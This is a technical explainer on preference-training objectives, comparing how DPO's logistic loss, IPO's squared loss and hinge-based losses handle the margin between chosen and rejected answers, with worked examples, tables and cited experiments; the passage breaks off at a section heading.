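# Should alignment objectives saturate once a preference is satisfied?

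## How preference training works and where an objective can saturate

Preference training follows pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, record which answer in each pair is better, and adjust the model to make the better kind more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) places preference training between instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks whose results a program can check. Preference training deals with qualities that are hard to check this way, such as tone or tact.

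Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. Answer A includes an important warning, answer B leaves it out, and the raters choose A. The model is equally likely to give either answer at first. After some training, A is twenty times as likely as B, so the model already prefers the better answer. Should further training raise the ratio to two hundred, and then to two thousand? Some training objectives keep raising it, but more and more weakly. Others stop at a target, and some lower the ratio if it overshoots. An objective saturates when a larger ratio, or a larger reward, brings little or no further gain. Saturation is hard if the gain becomes zero and soft if it only shrinks towards zero.

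### From comparisons to a reward

A preference pair records one comparison and consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. Comparisons are popular because they are easy to make. Zhao (2026) remarks in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves a 7.3 or an 8.1 and can still choose confidently between two answers. But the label doesn't show how much better the chosen answer was. In the medicine case, it records that A beat B, but not how much the raters valued the warning or how much extra length they would have accepted to get it. A single pair therefore doesn't determine how strong the model's preference should be. That has to come from an assumption about the raters or from a designer's choice of target.

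The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers A to B at

σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. The gap therefore represents how reliably raters would make the same choice again. Only gaps matter because, as Zhao points out, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction. A score of 5 means nothing by itself, so it is hard to cap the reward at "good enough".

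In the classic method, developers use the pairs to train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, its estimate of r. For each pair, training lowers the loss

−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

which falls as the gap between the two scores widens. The developers then turn to reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process maximizes

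average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. The KL divergence measures how far π's distribution of answers has moved from π_ref's. β sets how strongly that movement is penalized, so a larger β means less optimization pressure.

Training includes the penalty because the learned reward is a proxy for true quality. Developers fit it to a finite set of comparisons, so its scores for answers unlike those in the set are extrapolations. With enough optimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls, a problem called over-optimization. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) also found it in methods that use no separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

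The penalized objective has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the best model gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β).

The optimal policy shifts the reference model's probabilities towards answers with a high reward. When β is very large, this shift almost disappears. As β approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward.

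### Direct preference optimization

The same solution allows a shortcut, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced under the abbreviation DPO. If the best model follows from the reward, then the reward also follows from the best model. Taking logarithms and solving for r gives

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + a constant that depends only on the prompt.

A preference pair compares two answers to the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains is β times the margin, written Δ:

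Δ = log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)).

The margin is how much more training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer than that of the rejected one. Putting βΔ in place of the reward gap turns the reward model's loss into a loss on the language model itself:

DPO loss = −log σ(βΔ).

Developers can lower this loss directly on a fixed set of pairs, with no reward model and no sampling of new answers during training.

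The margin Δ measures how much the model's preference has changed relative to the reference model. In the medicine example, the odds of A against B rose from 1:1 to 20:1, so Δ is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3. If the reference model had already favoured A by 20:1, Δ would still have started at zero, and DPO would have pushed on that pair exactly as hard as on one where the reference model was undecided.

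The margin also doesn't measure the absolute probability of either answer, so it can grow while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Each DPO update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with a weight of σ(−βΔ) that shrinks as the margin grows. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling faster, and that some of the lost probability may go to answers that aren't in the data.

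DPO and its variants are widely used, including to train Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3. According to Lambert, reinforcement learning performed slightly better in several comparisons, but developers keep using these direct methods because they are simple. In most of the popular datasets for these methods, a strong AI model, rather than a human, now chooses the better answer.

### Three losses and how hard they push

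DPO's loss is one of a family of losses. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice between two answers as a classification problem, where the model predicts which answer was preferred. Any standard classification loss f can then serve as a preference loss. Training calculates x = βΔ for each pair and minimizes the average of f(x).

DPO uses the logistic loss, which can be written as log(1 + e^−x). Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − x), and identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the squared loss, (x − 1)².

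These are tidied-up forms. The original *SLiC-HF* (2023) applied its hinge to the likelihoods of the two answers without dividing by the reference model's, and added a separate term to keep the model near its starting point. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit the version used here to a later refinement by Liu and colleagues. They also write IPO's target as Δ = 1/(2τ), where τ is the weight on the KL penalty. This is equivalent to x = 1 if β = 2τ.

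The table gives the rate at which each loss falls as x grows. Training widens the margin where this rate is positive and narrows it where the rate is negative. The hinge loss has a corner at x = 1, where its slope is undefined, so the table follows the common convention of entering zero.

| x = βΔ | Logistic (DPO) | Hinge (SLiC) | Squared (IPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
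| 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0 | −2 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0 | −6 |

The logistic loss always favors a larger margin between the chosen and rejected answers, the hinge loss stops increasing the margin once it reaches a target, and the squared loss reduces the margin if it exceeds the target. Tang and colleagues show that when the chosen and rejected answers are perfectly separable, the logistic loss pushes the margin toward infinity. When raters disagree about the same pair, the effects of their opposing labels can balance at a finite margin.

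DPO saturates in a soft sense. Its logistic loss falls from 0.69 at x = 0 to 0.018 at x = 4, which is about 97% of the total reduction possible for a pair. But there is no margin at which a consistently labelled pair stops contributing, and the dispute is over whether these small contributions, added up over many pairs and many steps, do harm or good.

A finite target can still require a large change. The target x = 1 corresponds to Δ = 1/β. With β = 0.1, the value in the hinge-loss example that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives for the training library TRL, the target is Δ = 10, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by about 22,000. Log-probabilities add up over all the words of an answer, so a shift of 10 spread over a few hundred words is slight at each one. The choice of β can matter as much as the choice of loss. Tang and colleagues note that the logistic loss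 needs a larger β than the other two to keep the model equally close to the reference, so a comparison at equal β mixes the effect of the loss's shape with the effect of its strength.

Designers can also combine hard and soft saturation. *SLIME* (2026) defines the margin as the difference in log-probability between the two answers, with no reference model. It multiplies a hinge, which is zero once the margin reaches a hard limit, by a smooth gate that weakens the loss as the margin passes a second, soft threshold. Once a pair reaches the hard limit, this term no longer pushes the model to widen the margin, whereas DPO's push shrinks as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

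### Loss, reward, goals and search

So far, this section has discussed saturation of the loss, the signal that training draws from each pair. Two other things can also saturate, and they are easy to confuse with the loss.

One place an objective can saturate is the reward. Suppose the reference model gives three possible answers to a prompt equally often, and the reward model scores them 0, 3 and 5. With β = 1, the exact solution above gives the top answer 88% of the time and the middle one 12%. If the reward is capped at 3, those two answers have the same reward, so the solution gives each of them 49% of the time. The cap removes the incentive to exploit the score of 5 if it was a reward model error, but loses a real improvement if the score was right.

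A saturating loss does not put a ceiling on the reward. Developers could train the reward model with a hinge loss, which falls to zero for a training pair once the preferred answer scores at least 1 point higher than the rejected one. The finished reward model can still give an unfamiliar answer a far higher score than anything in its data, and reinforcement learning will then move the language model towards that answer.

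An objective can also saturate in the agent's own goals, the outcomes that a finished system works towards when it acts. An agent looking for a flight under $300 might book the first acceptable ticket, or it might keep searching for a cheaper one for as long as it is allowed to. The first policy is called satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a threshold instead of seeking the best one. Results about losses are weak evidence about an agent's goals, because training can produce either kind of agent with either kind of loss. If the chosen answer in every pair is the one that stops at the first acceptable ticket, DPO teaches satisficing even though its loss is unbounded. Conversely, a capped reward does not guarantee a satiable goal, since an agent that never stops looking for cheaper tickets would also have reached the cap during training.

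A fourth option leaves all three unchanged and limits the search. In the example with three answers, raising β from 1 to 2 without any cap lowers the top answer's share from 88% to 69%. The model still favours the answer that scored 5 over the one that scored 3, but less strongly. Stopping training early serves a similar purpose, as does using a quantilizer, an agent that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of options.

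There are five positions on whether alignment objectives should saturate. Defenders of unbounded losses keep the logistic form and rely on its shrinking gradient, a suitable β and a sensible stopping point. Others want the loss to stop at a finite margin. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard preference losses drive margins towards infinity and that training should bound them. A third group would cap or flatten the reward. A fourth would leave the objective as it is and restrict how hard the system optimizes it. The last would build agents whose goals can be fully satisfied. Some of these positions are compatible. A developer can use a hinge loss and a KL penalty together, and many arguments for limiting optimization apply regardless of the loss.

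### Three meanings of "calibration"

The word "calibration" turns up throughout this debate with three meanings.

In statistics, a loss is classification-calibrated if its minimizer always gets the direction of a preference right, so that if more than half of raters would choose A over B, the fitted gap favours A. Tang and colleagues, who discuss this property as Bayes consistency, tie it to a condition on convex losses. The loss must be falling at x = 0, so that the first update favours the preferred response. All three losses meet this condition, as the top row of the table shows. The property does not guarantee that the size of the gap reflects the strength of the preference.

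Confidence calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Huang and colleagues measure it with the expected calibration error. They sort a model's answers into ten bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. If a model is 90% confident in a hundred answers and sixty are correct, that bin has a difference of 0.30. A model can match the raters' choices perfectly and still state a wrong date with near certainty. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that DPO fits σ(βΔ), the probability that one answer beats another in a comparison, and not π(y), the probability that the model produces a given answer.

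In Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), "calibration" means adjusting the likelihoods of whole answers to match a ranking, so that better answers become more likely than worse ones. SLiC's hinge loss is classification-calibrated, but the method's name is not evidence that the resulting model is less confident when it is wrong.

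## The case against saturation

The logistic loss always rewards a wider margin. Its defenders see no fault in this because the loss is based on likelihood, and minimizing it makes the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians estimate a coin's bias from a series of tosses in the same way. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the loss has a natural baseline of log 2, about 0.69, which is the loss of a model that treats every comparison as a coin flip. The distance below that baseline measures how much better the trained model explains the choices than chance does. On this view, the right margin should be estimated from the raters' choices, and a designer who fixes a target in advance is guessing at it.

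### The margin each loss settles on

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers and a fraction p of them prefers A. (A single soft label, such as "A, with probability p", leads to the same mathematics.) Write x = βΔ for A's scaled margin over B. Each vote for A contributes f(x) to the loss and each vote for B contributes f(−x), so the average loss is

p f(x) + (1 − p) f(−x).

Training settles where this average is lowest.

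For the logistic loss, the slope of the average is −p σ(−x) + (1 − p) σ(x). Since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x), this simplifies to σ(x) − p, which is zero when σ(x) = p, or

x = log(p / (1 − p)).

The average squared loss is p(x − 1)² + (1 − p)(x + 1)². Its slope is 2(x − (2p − 1)), so the best margin is x = 2p − 1.

The hinge loss, by contrast, averages 1 − (2p − 1)x between x = −1 and x = 1, so it falls as x increases for any p above one half. Beyond x = 1, the votes for A add nothing to the loss, while the votes for B raise it at the rate 1 − p. The average loss is therefore lowest at x = 1 for every p between one half and one.

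| Share of raters preferring A | Logistic | Squared | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 | 1 |

At these margins, with β = 0.1, the logistic loss multiplies the odds of A by about 7 on the near-tie, while the hinge multiplies them by about 22,000, even though almost half of the raters preferred B. On the clear case, the hinge again multiplies the odds by about 22,000, but the logistic loss multiplies them by about six trillion. Even when spread over a long answer, that is a much larger departure from the reference model than either of the other losses would produce.

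*Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) provides the theory behind the hinge's column. It treats the hinge, the logistic loss and several others as surrogates for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong classification and 0 for a right one, and is hard to minimize directly. A surrogate is classification-calibrated if, whenever p differs from one half, the best margin with the wrong sign has a higher average loss than the best margin overall. At p = 0.55, the hinge's lowest average loss is 0.90, and the lowest it reaches with a margin at or below zero is 1. At p = 0.95, the two figures are 0.10 and 1. The hinge passes the test both times. The strength of the preference changes how much a wrong sign would add to the average loss, 0.10 in the first case and 0.90 in the second, but not the best margin.

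A spam filter only has to classify each message correctly, by any margin. But a language model samples its answers, so the size of the margin between a better answer and a worse one affects how often users see the worse one.

The argument is weaker against other losses that stop at a target. The squared loss also preserves p, on a scale that ends at 1. So does the truncated quadratic, max(0, 1 − x)², which Bartlett and colleagues include among their surrogates. Like the hinge, it stops pushing at x = 1, but with divided raters it settles at 2p − 1. The hinge loses the strength of the preference because its slope is constant before the target, and a designer can keep the stopping point without the constant slope.

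The additivity of margins is still a reason to prefer the logistic scale. For the same prompt, A's margin over C equals A's margin over B plus B's margin over C. Suppose raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, B to C 88% of the time and A to C 98% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for reward gaps of 2, 2 and 4. The logistic loss can fit all three comparisons exactly. The squared loss can't, because it would need margins of 0.76, 0.76 and 0.96, and the first two add up to 1.52. When raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, only the log-odds scale recovers the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective. Otherwise, the logistic loss can't fit every comparison exactly either.

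### Slow growth towards the maximum margin

When all the raters agree, p = 1 and the best logistic margin is infinite. Opponents of saturation reply that the margin grows so slowly in training that this hardly matters. Once a pair's margin x is large, the push on it is close to e^−x, so the margin reaches roughly log t after t steps. In these idealized units, a pair takes about 150 steps to reach x = 5 and about 22,000 to reach x = 10.

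Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that whole datasets follow the same law, at least for linear models. A linear model scores each example by a weighted sum of its features. If some set of weights classifies every example correctly, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, and under gradient descent the weights follow

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

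where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The loss falls like 1/t, while the weights grow only like log t.

The vector ŵ is the maximum-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The margin is the lowest score of any example relative to the size of the weights, so it can improve even when raw scores stay the same. Gradient descent moves the weights toward the direction of ŵ because an example's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its score grows. Late in training, nearly all of the gradient comes from the examples with the lowest scores. In a linear reward model, these would be the pairs that the model ranks correctly by the narrowest gap.

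This makes the small, never-ending push of the logistic loss useful. The direction of the weights approaches ŵ at a rate of about 1/log t, far more slowly than the loss falls, so the solution can keep improving when the loss is already negligible. Soudry and colleagues offer this to explain why further training can help after the training error reaches zero, even if the loss on held-out data rises (larger weights make the remaining errors more confident). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) connects a large margin to performance on new data through standard theory, which gives such classifiers better guarantees. According to *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), gradient descent on losses with exponential tails, such as the logistic loss, also approaches the maximum margin at the optimal rate. A hinge loss on its own ends training as soon as every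 example clears the target, whatever the weights are at that point.

Much of this may not carry over to DPO. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) shows that the result holds for large constant step sizes, but Soudry and colleagues stress that it is specific to gradient descent and changes with Adam, the type of optimizer that developers commonly use for language models. Language models are also not linear, and convergence at a rate of 1/log t is too slow for a few passes over the data to get near the limit. The hinge loss can also reach the maximum margin if the developer penalizes the size of the weights, as a support vector machine does. The shrinking of the gradient as the margin grows probably carries over better, and it makes "unbounded" a poor description of what a finite training run does.

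### When the push fades too early

Two papers from 2026 go further and argue that DPO already reduces the weight on a pair too soon. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, call this problem premature satisfaction, and it arises on pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly. Suppose the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the rejected answer as the chosen one, which is a log-odds of −3. Training brings the log-odds up to −1, so the rejected answer is still 2.7 times as likely. But the margin Δ measures improvement over the reference model, so it is already 2, and with β = 1 the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.12.

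A loss with a finite target could do worse on this pair. With β = 1, the hinge and squared losses both have a target of Δ = 1, where the rejected answer is still about 7 times as likely as the chosen one. The hinge loss would stop increasing Δ there. The logistic loss would keep increasing it, though weakly, and with enough steps would make the chosen answer more likely.

Yuan and colleagues tested three versions of Llama-3-8B on the preference dataset UltraFeedback. Even the best version, which had already gone through preference training by another method, gave the rejected answer a higher probability than the chosen one in about 45% of pairs. Yuan and colleagues did not adjust for length, and longer answers tend to have lower total probabilities, so in some of these pairs the chosen answer may have had the lower probability only because it was longer.

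Their remedy, HyPO, keeps the logistic loss but measures progress from even odds whenever the reference model favours the rejected answer. In the example, this raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.73. To test this change alone, they trained two copies of the same Llama-3-8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback for one epoch with identical settings, one with DPO and one with HyPO. The DPO model gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 55.9% of held-out pairs, and the HyPO model did so in 60.4%. HyPO also won 55.9% of head-to-head comparisons judged by GPT-4. The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on two benchmarks, comes from a version with a better reference model and an extra margin that the chosen answer must overcome. In the Llama-3 ablation, removing both additions cut HyPO's 8.9-point lead over DPO by 4.2 points.

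The controlled test used β = 0.01, where a margin of 2 barely lowers the weight (to 0.495). Premature satisfaction can only matter there if log-probability gaps reach about 100, which is possible for long answers but far from the worked example. The hinge's target would likewise be Δ = 100, so it would rarely stop too early. HyPO also depends on accurate labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes harder in the wrong direction than DPO when the reference model is right and the label is wrong.

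*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) identifies another cause of the same stall. One weight, σ(−βΔ), scales the updates on both answers, and training can shrink it just by making the rejected answer less likely. With β = 0.1, a drop of 40 in the rejected answer's log-probability takes the weight to 0.018, even if the chosen answer's log-probability has not changed. Learning on the chosen answer then almost halts.

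Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected answer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks once that answer's words become very improbable. One version of the gate uses the geometric mean of the word probabilities, and the other uses the lowest tenth. Mouiche and Bahi tested both on four models with 410 million to 7 billion parameters and two preference datasets. In the smallest model, Pythia-410M, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, DPO lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by 11.9, while the gated versions raised it by 1.2 to 1.3. The average weight on the updates fell by 43.5% over the measured stretch of training with DPO and by about 25% with a gate. The gates slowed this decline in seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was LLaMA-7B on UltraFeedback, where the weight fell by only 5% with DPO but by 14% with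 one of the gates.

These results show that learning on the chosen answer lasted longer, but they are awkward evidence against saturation. Gate-DPO's final margins were smaller than DPO's, at about 8.5 to 8.9 against 14.5. In the same Pythia experiment, IPO, which has a finite target and no gate, lowered the chosen answers' log-probability by only 1.0, and Cal-DPO, which adds fixed targets for both answers to the logistic loss, raised it by 1.0. So most of the damage disappeared when the loss had a finite target. The gate also reduces the direct effect of the rejected answer's update on the chosen one, so the longer-lasting weight cannot account for all of the improvement. Users might notice the difference, since AI judges preferred the gated models' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons, but the test used only 30 prompts.

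HyPO changes the point from which the loss measures progress, and Gate-DPO changes which of the two answers has to move. Both keep the logistic loss's shrinking gradient once a pair is ranked correctly, and neither paper argues for pushing harder on every pair.

### How β decides where training stalls

In practice the logistic loss always stalls somewhere, and Kruzhilov worked out where. The push on Δ itself is β σ(−βΔ), with an extra factor of β compared with the push on x. Suppose that training effectively ends for a pair when this push falls below some tolerance ε, which stands for gradient noise, the declining learning rate and the limited number of steps. Setting β σ(−βΔ) = ε and solving for the margin gives

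Δ* = (1/β) log(β/ε − 1).

The push is strongest at the start, where Δ = 0 and it equals β/2. If β is at or below 2ε, the push is no greater than the tolerance from the first step, and the model hardly moves. Kruzhilov calls this the dead zone. As β increases beyond this zone, Δ* rises to a peak and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero and writing v = β/ε − 1 gives 1 + 1/v = log v. The solution is v ≈ 3.6, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6ε.

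This qualifies the rule that a smaller β means more optimization pressure. The rule describes the optimum of the objective, which a run with a very small β may never get close to at a fixed learning rate.

Kruzhilov tested the prediction by training Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent, changing only β. The table shows part of the sweep, with the margin and the KL divergence measured on held-out data.

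| β | Mean margin Δ | KL divergence per token |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.0025 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.075 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 0.01 |

The peak implies a tolerance of about 0.0006 and a dead zone below roughly β = 0.0012. The run at β = 0.0005 still reached a margin of 16, so the zone is not completely dead, but the overall shape matches the formula. Kruzhilov estimated the tolerance from the same sweep, so the match is a consistency check, not an independent test.

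Developers who use Adam will rarely encounter the dead zone, because Adam divides each update by the typical size of recent gradients, which cancels the extra factor of β. Kruzhilov estimates that this cancellation fails early in training only when β is about 0.00001 or lower, far below the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2. Dividing the whole loss by β also removes the dead zone without changing the optimum. The problem also varies between losses. In the form of IPO that Kruzhilov analyses, the initial push is 1/β, so it grows as β shrinks.

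The loss curve is a poor guide to whether a run has stalled. On UltraFeedback, Kruzhilov compared a run at β = 0.01 with one at β = 0.02 and half the learning rate. Their validation losses were almost identical, but the first model had moved about three times as far from the reference model in KL divergence, and their win rates on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark differed by about 14 percentage points. A developer who takes a flat loss as a sign that the preferences are satisfied could be looking at a run that has barely started, or at one where the model has already moved a long way.

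### One label per pair

The likelihood argument depends on p, which most preference datasets don't contain because they hold only one label for each pair. A single vote for A gives p = 1, for which the logistic loss has its best margin at infinity, the squared loss at 1 and the hinge loss anywhere from 1 upwards. A pair on which 55% of raters would choose A and a pair on which 95% would choose A look the same if each gets one vote for A. The logistic loss then pushes equally hard on both, although their best margins under the true p are 0.20 and 2.94. The 55% pair also has a 45% chance of getting a vote for B, in which case the logistic loss pushes its margin towards infinity in the wrong direction.

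Defenders can answer that a model does not learn each pair in isolation. If a dataset contains thousands of pairs that compare a shorter answer with a more thorough one, and the labels split 70 to 30, then a model that treats these pairs alike will settle on a finite margin close to the one that repeated labels would have produced. This works as long as the model cannot tell the pairs apart well enough to fit each label separately. That is a reasonable hope for a single pass through the data, because the model has not yet trained on a pair when it first sees it and so cannot have memorized the label. It is much less reasonable for the five or six passes that Mouiche and Bahi used, and for large models generally.

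Label smoothing is another fix. Kruzhilov's survey of DPO variants includes cDPO, which assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε and increases the margin only until σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, the best margin is x = 2.94 for every pair, whether it is a near-tie or a clear case. But this means that the repaired logistic loss saturates at a finite target chosen by the designer, and it pulls larger margins back down to that target.

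Better data would restore the original argument. Several raters could label each pair, or, since AI models now supply most of the labels, developers could query the judge repeatedly and record how often its answer changes. Repeated queries would measure the judge's consistency, which may differ from how divided people are, but they would at least give the likelihood a p to estimate. When each pair has a single label that the model can fit individually, DPO's final margin depends on β, the optimizer and the length of the run, a problem that IPO's finite target directly addresses.

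## The case for losses that stop at a finite margin

When each pair has a single label, no finite margin minimizes the logistic loss. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) traced this to the way DPO converts preferences into rewards, and they proposed identity preference optimization (IPO) to fix it. Their argument is about the optimum of the loss, where training would settle if it ran long enough.

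### How unanimous labels cancel the KL penalty

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that covers both methods. Take an answer from the model and a second answer from the distribution that supplied the data, and let p be the probability that raters prefer the first. Training maximizes

average of Ψ(p) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where Ψ is any function that never decreases. It sets how much a rise in p is worth. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, Ψ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) gives the same optimal model as DPO.

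This function has no upper limit. Raising p from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to its value, and so does raising p from 98% to 99.3%. At p = 1 the value is infinite, but the KL penalty stays finite. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, a model that always gives A incurs a penalty of β log 2, or about 0.69β. The infinite reward outweighs this penalty however large the developer makes β, so the optimal model never gives B.

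Preference datasets show unanimous agreement (p = 1) far more often than it exists among raters. Suppose 80% of raters would choose A over B and the developer asks three of them. All three will choose A 51% of the time (0.8³), and the dataset will then show p = 1. If the developer asks only one rater per pair, every preference looks unanimous.

Reinforcement learning with a separate reward model suffers less from this, according to Azar and colleagues, because developers regularize the reward model and its scores never approach infinity. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. Early stopping can replace it, and the slow growth of logistic margins also helps, but then the length of the training run limits the model's drift, which β is meant to do.

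### IPO's target

IPO uses Ψ(p) = p. No answer can win more than 100% of its comparisons, so the reward has a ceiling and the KL penalty always counts. The optimal model gives an answer y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(w(y) / β), where w(y) is the answer's average win probability against answers from the data distribution. For two answers this means

Δ = (w(A) − w(B)) / β.

Suppose A and B are equally common in the data and in the reference model. Half of A's opponents are copies of A, which it beats half the time, and the other half are B. If A always beats B, then w(A) = ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75 and w(B) = 0.25. The margin is 0.5/β, and the model outputs A with probability σ(0.5/β). If A beats B only 80% of the time, the margin is 0.3/β.

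The table shows how often the optimal model gives A, first when training uses the true preference of 80% and then when three raters happen to agree.

| β | DPO, p = 0.8 | DPO, p = 1 | IPO, p = 0.8 | IPO, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 100% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 100% | 50.7% | 51.2% |

At β = 10, if three raters happen to agree, DPO's optimum moves from 53.5% to 100%, while IPO's moves by half a percentage point. At β = 0.1, IPO's optimum also comes close to 100%. A finite target restores β's effect, but the developer still has to choose a β large enough to restrain the model.

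Nobody knows the win probabilities in advance, so Azar and colleagues derived a loss that needs only the recorded choices. Each comparison enters twice, once in each order. The first copy pulls the winner's margin over the loser towards 1/β, and the second pulls the loser's margin over the winner towards 0. The loser's margin is −Δ, so the average is

½ [(Δ − 1/β)² + Δ²],

which equals (Δ − 1/(2β))² plus a constant. IPO therefore regresses the margin on a target of 1/(2β). (The squared loss tabulated earlier has its target at 1/β only because it sets β to twice the weight on the KL penalty.) With β = 0.1, the target is 5, which multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 148.

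Azar and colleagues first compared IPO with DPO on a very small problem, with three possible answers, no prompts and one vote each for A over B, B over C and A over C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO put all its probability on A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference model when β was large. When an answer never won a comparison, DPO drove its probability to zero regardless of β, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on β. They expect DPO's failure in this second case to be much more common in practice, since most possible answers appear in a dataset rarely or never. They trained no language model, but others have since adopted IPO for its bounded reward. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) bases one version of its training on IPO because DPO's implicit reward can grow until it dominates the KL term.

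### What a finite margin leaves uncontrolled

IPO sets its target margin relative to the reference model, so when the reference model ranks a pair wrongly, IPO can stop widening the margin before the ranking is corrected. According to *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), avoiding this requires a target larger than the reference model's error on every such pair.

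Like DPO, IPO does not constrain absolute probabilities. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO controls only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so both answers can become less likely. In Mouiche and Bahi's smallest model, however, the chosen answers lost far less probability under IPO than under DPO.

Misleading labels are a harder problem. A finite target limits how far a bad label can move a model trained with IPO, but in two examples from Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), *Sail into the Headwind*, even a limited step does substantial damage. The first has three possible answers, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The dataset covers the best answer well, but a poor answer appears in a single comparison and wins it by luck. They proved that, with a probability of roughly one in ten, DPO and IPO then both fall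 more than 0.15 short of the best achievable average reward, whatever the β and however large the rest of the dataset. In the second, the model starts out optimal, but a good, rarely compared answer loses by chance, and training makes the model worse.

### Hinge losses and where they start

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the general form of a hinge loss as

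max(0, m − (s_chosen − s_rejected)),

where s is any score for an answer and m ≥ 0 is the target. SLiC scores answers by their likelihood. The hinge version of DPO uses s = β log(π / π_ref) and m = 1, which gives max(0, 1 − βΔ). Training updates the same weights for every pair, so later updates on other pairs can still carry a finished pair past its target, and nothing in the hinge will bring it back, as IPO would.

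The position of the target matters as much as its existence. In *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, the computer scientist Kyunghyun Cho examines the loss

max(0, γ L_ref − β L),

where L is the trained model's log-odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one and L_ref is the reference model's. If γ = β, this is max(0, −βΔ), a hinge with its target at zero. Training usually starts from the reference model, where Δ = 0, so the loss is already zero on every pair and the model learns almost nothing. If γ = 0, only pairs that the model ranks wrongly contribute, and each drops out at even odds. If γ is larger than β, the loss at the start is positive only on pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. With γ = 2β and reference log-odds of −3, for example, the target is −6, which the untrained model has already passed.

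Cho's finding applies to a target of zero. The version with m = 1 starts with a loss of 1 and its maximum gradient. Ordinary DPO starts with a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and half its maximum gradient, so Cho is mistaken in adding that it would also start with a loss close to zero and learn very little.

The two losses are connected, though. Yang and colleagues prove that DPO's loss divided by β approaches max(0, L_ref − L) as β goes to infinity. In that limit, DPO is a margin-ranking loss whose target is the reference model's log-odds, which are negative whenever the reference model prefers the rejected answer. The limit gives a geometric picture of the premature satisfaction that Yuan and colleagues described, but it describes DPO poorly at ordinary settings. With β = 0.1, the gradient of DPO's loss with respect to L falls to half its starting value only at Δ = 11, so DPO still pushes the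 model well past the reference log-odds.

### IPO and SLiC against DPO on benchmarks

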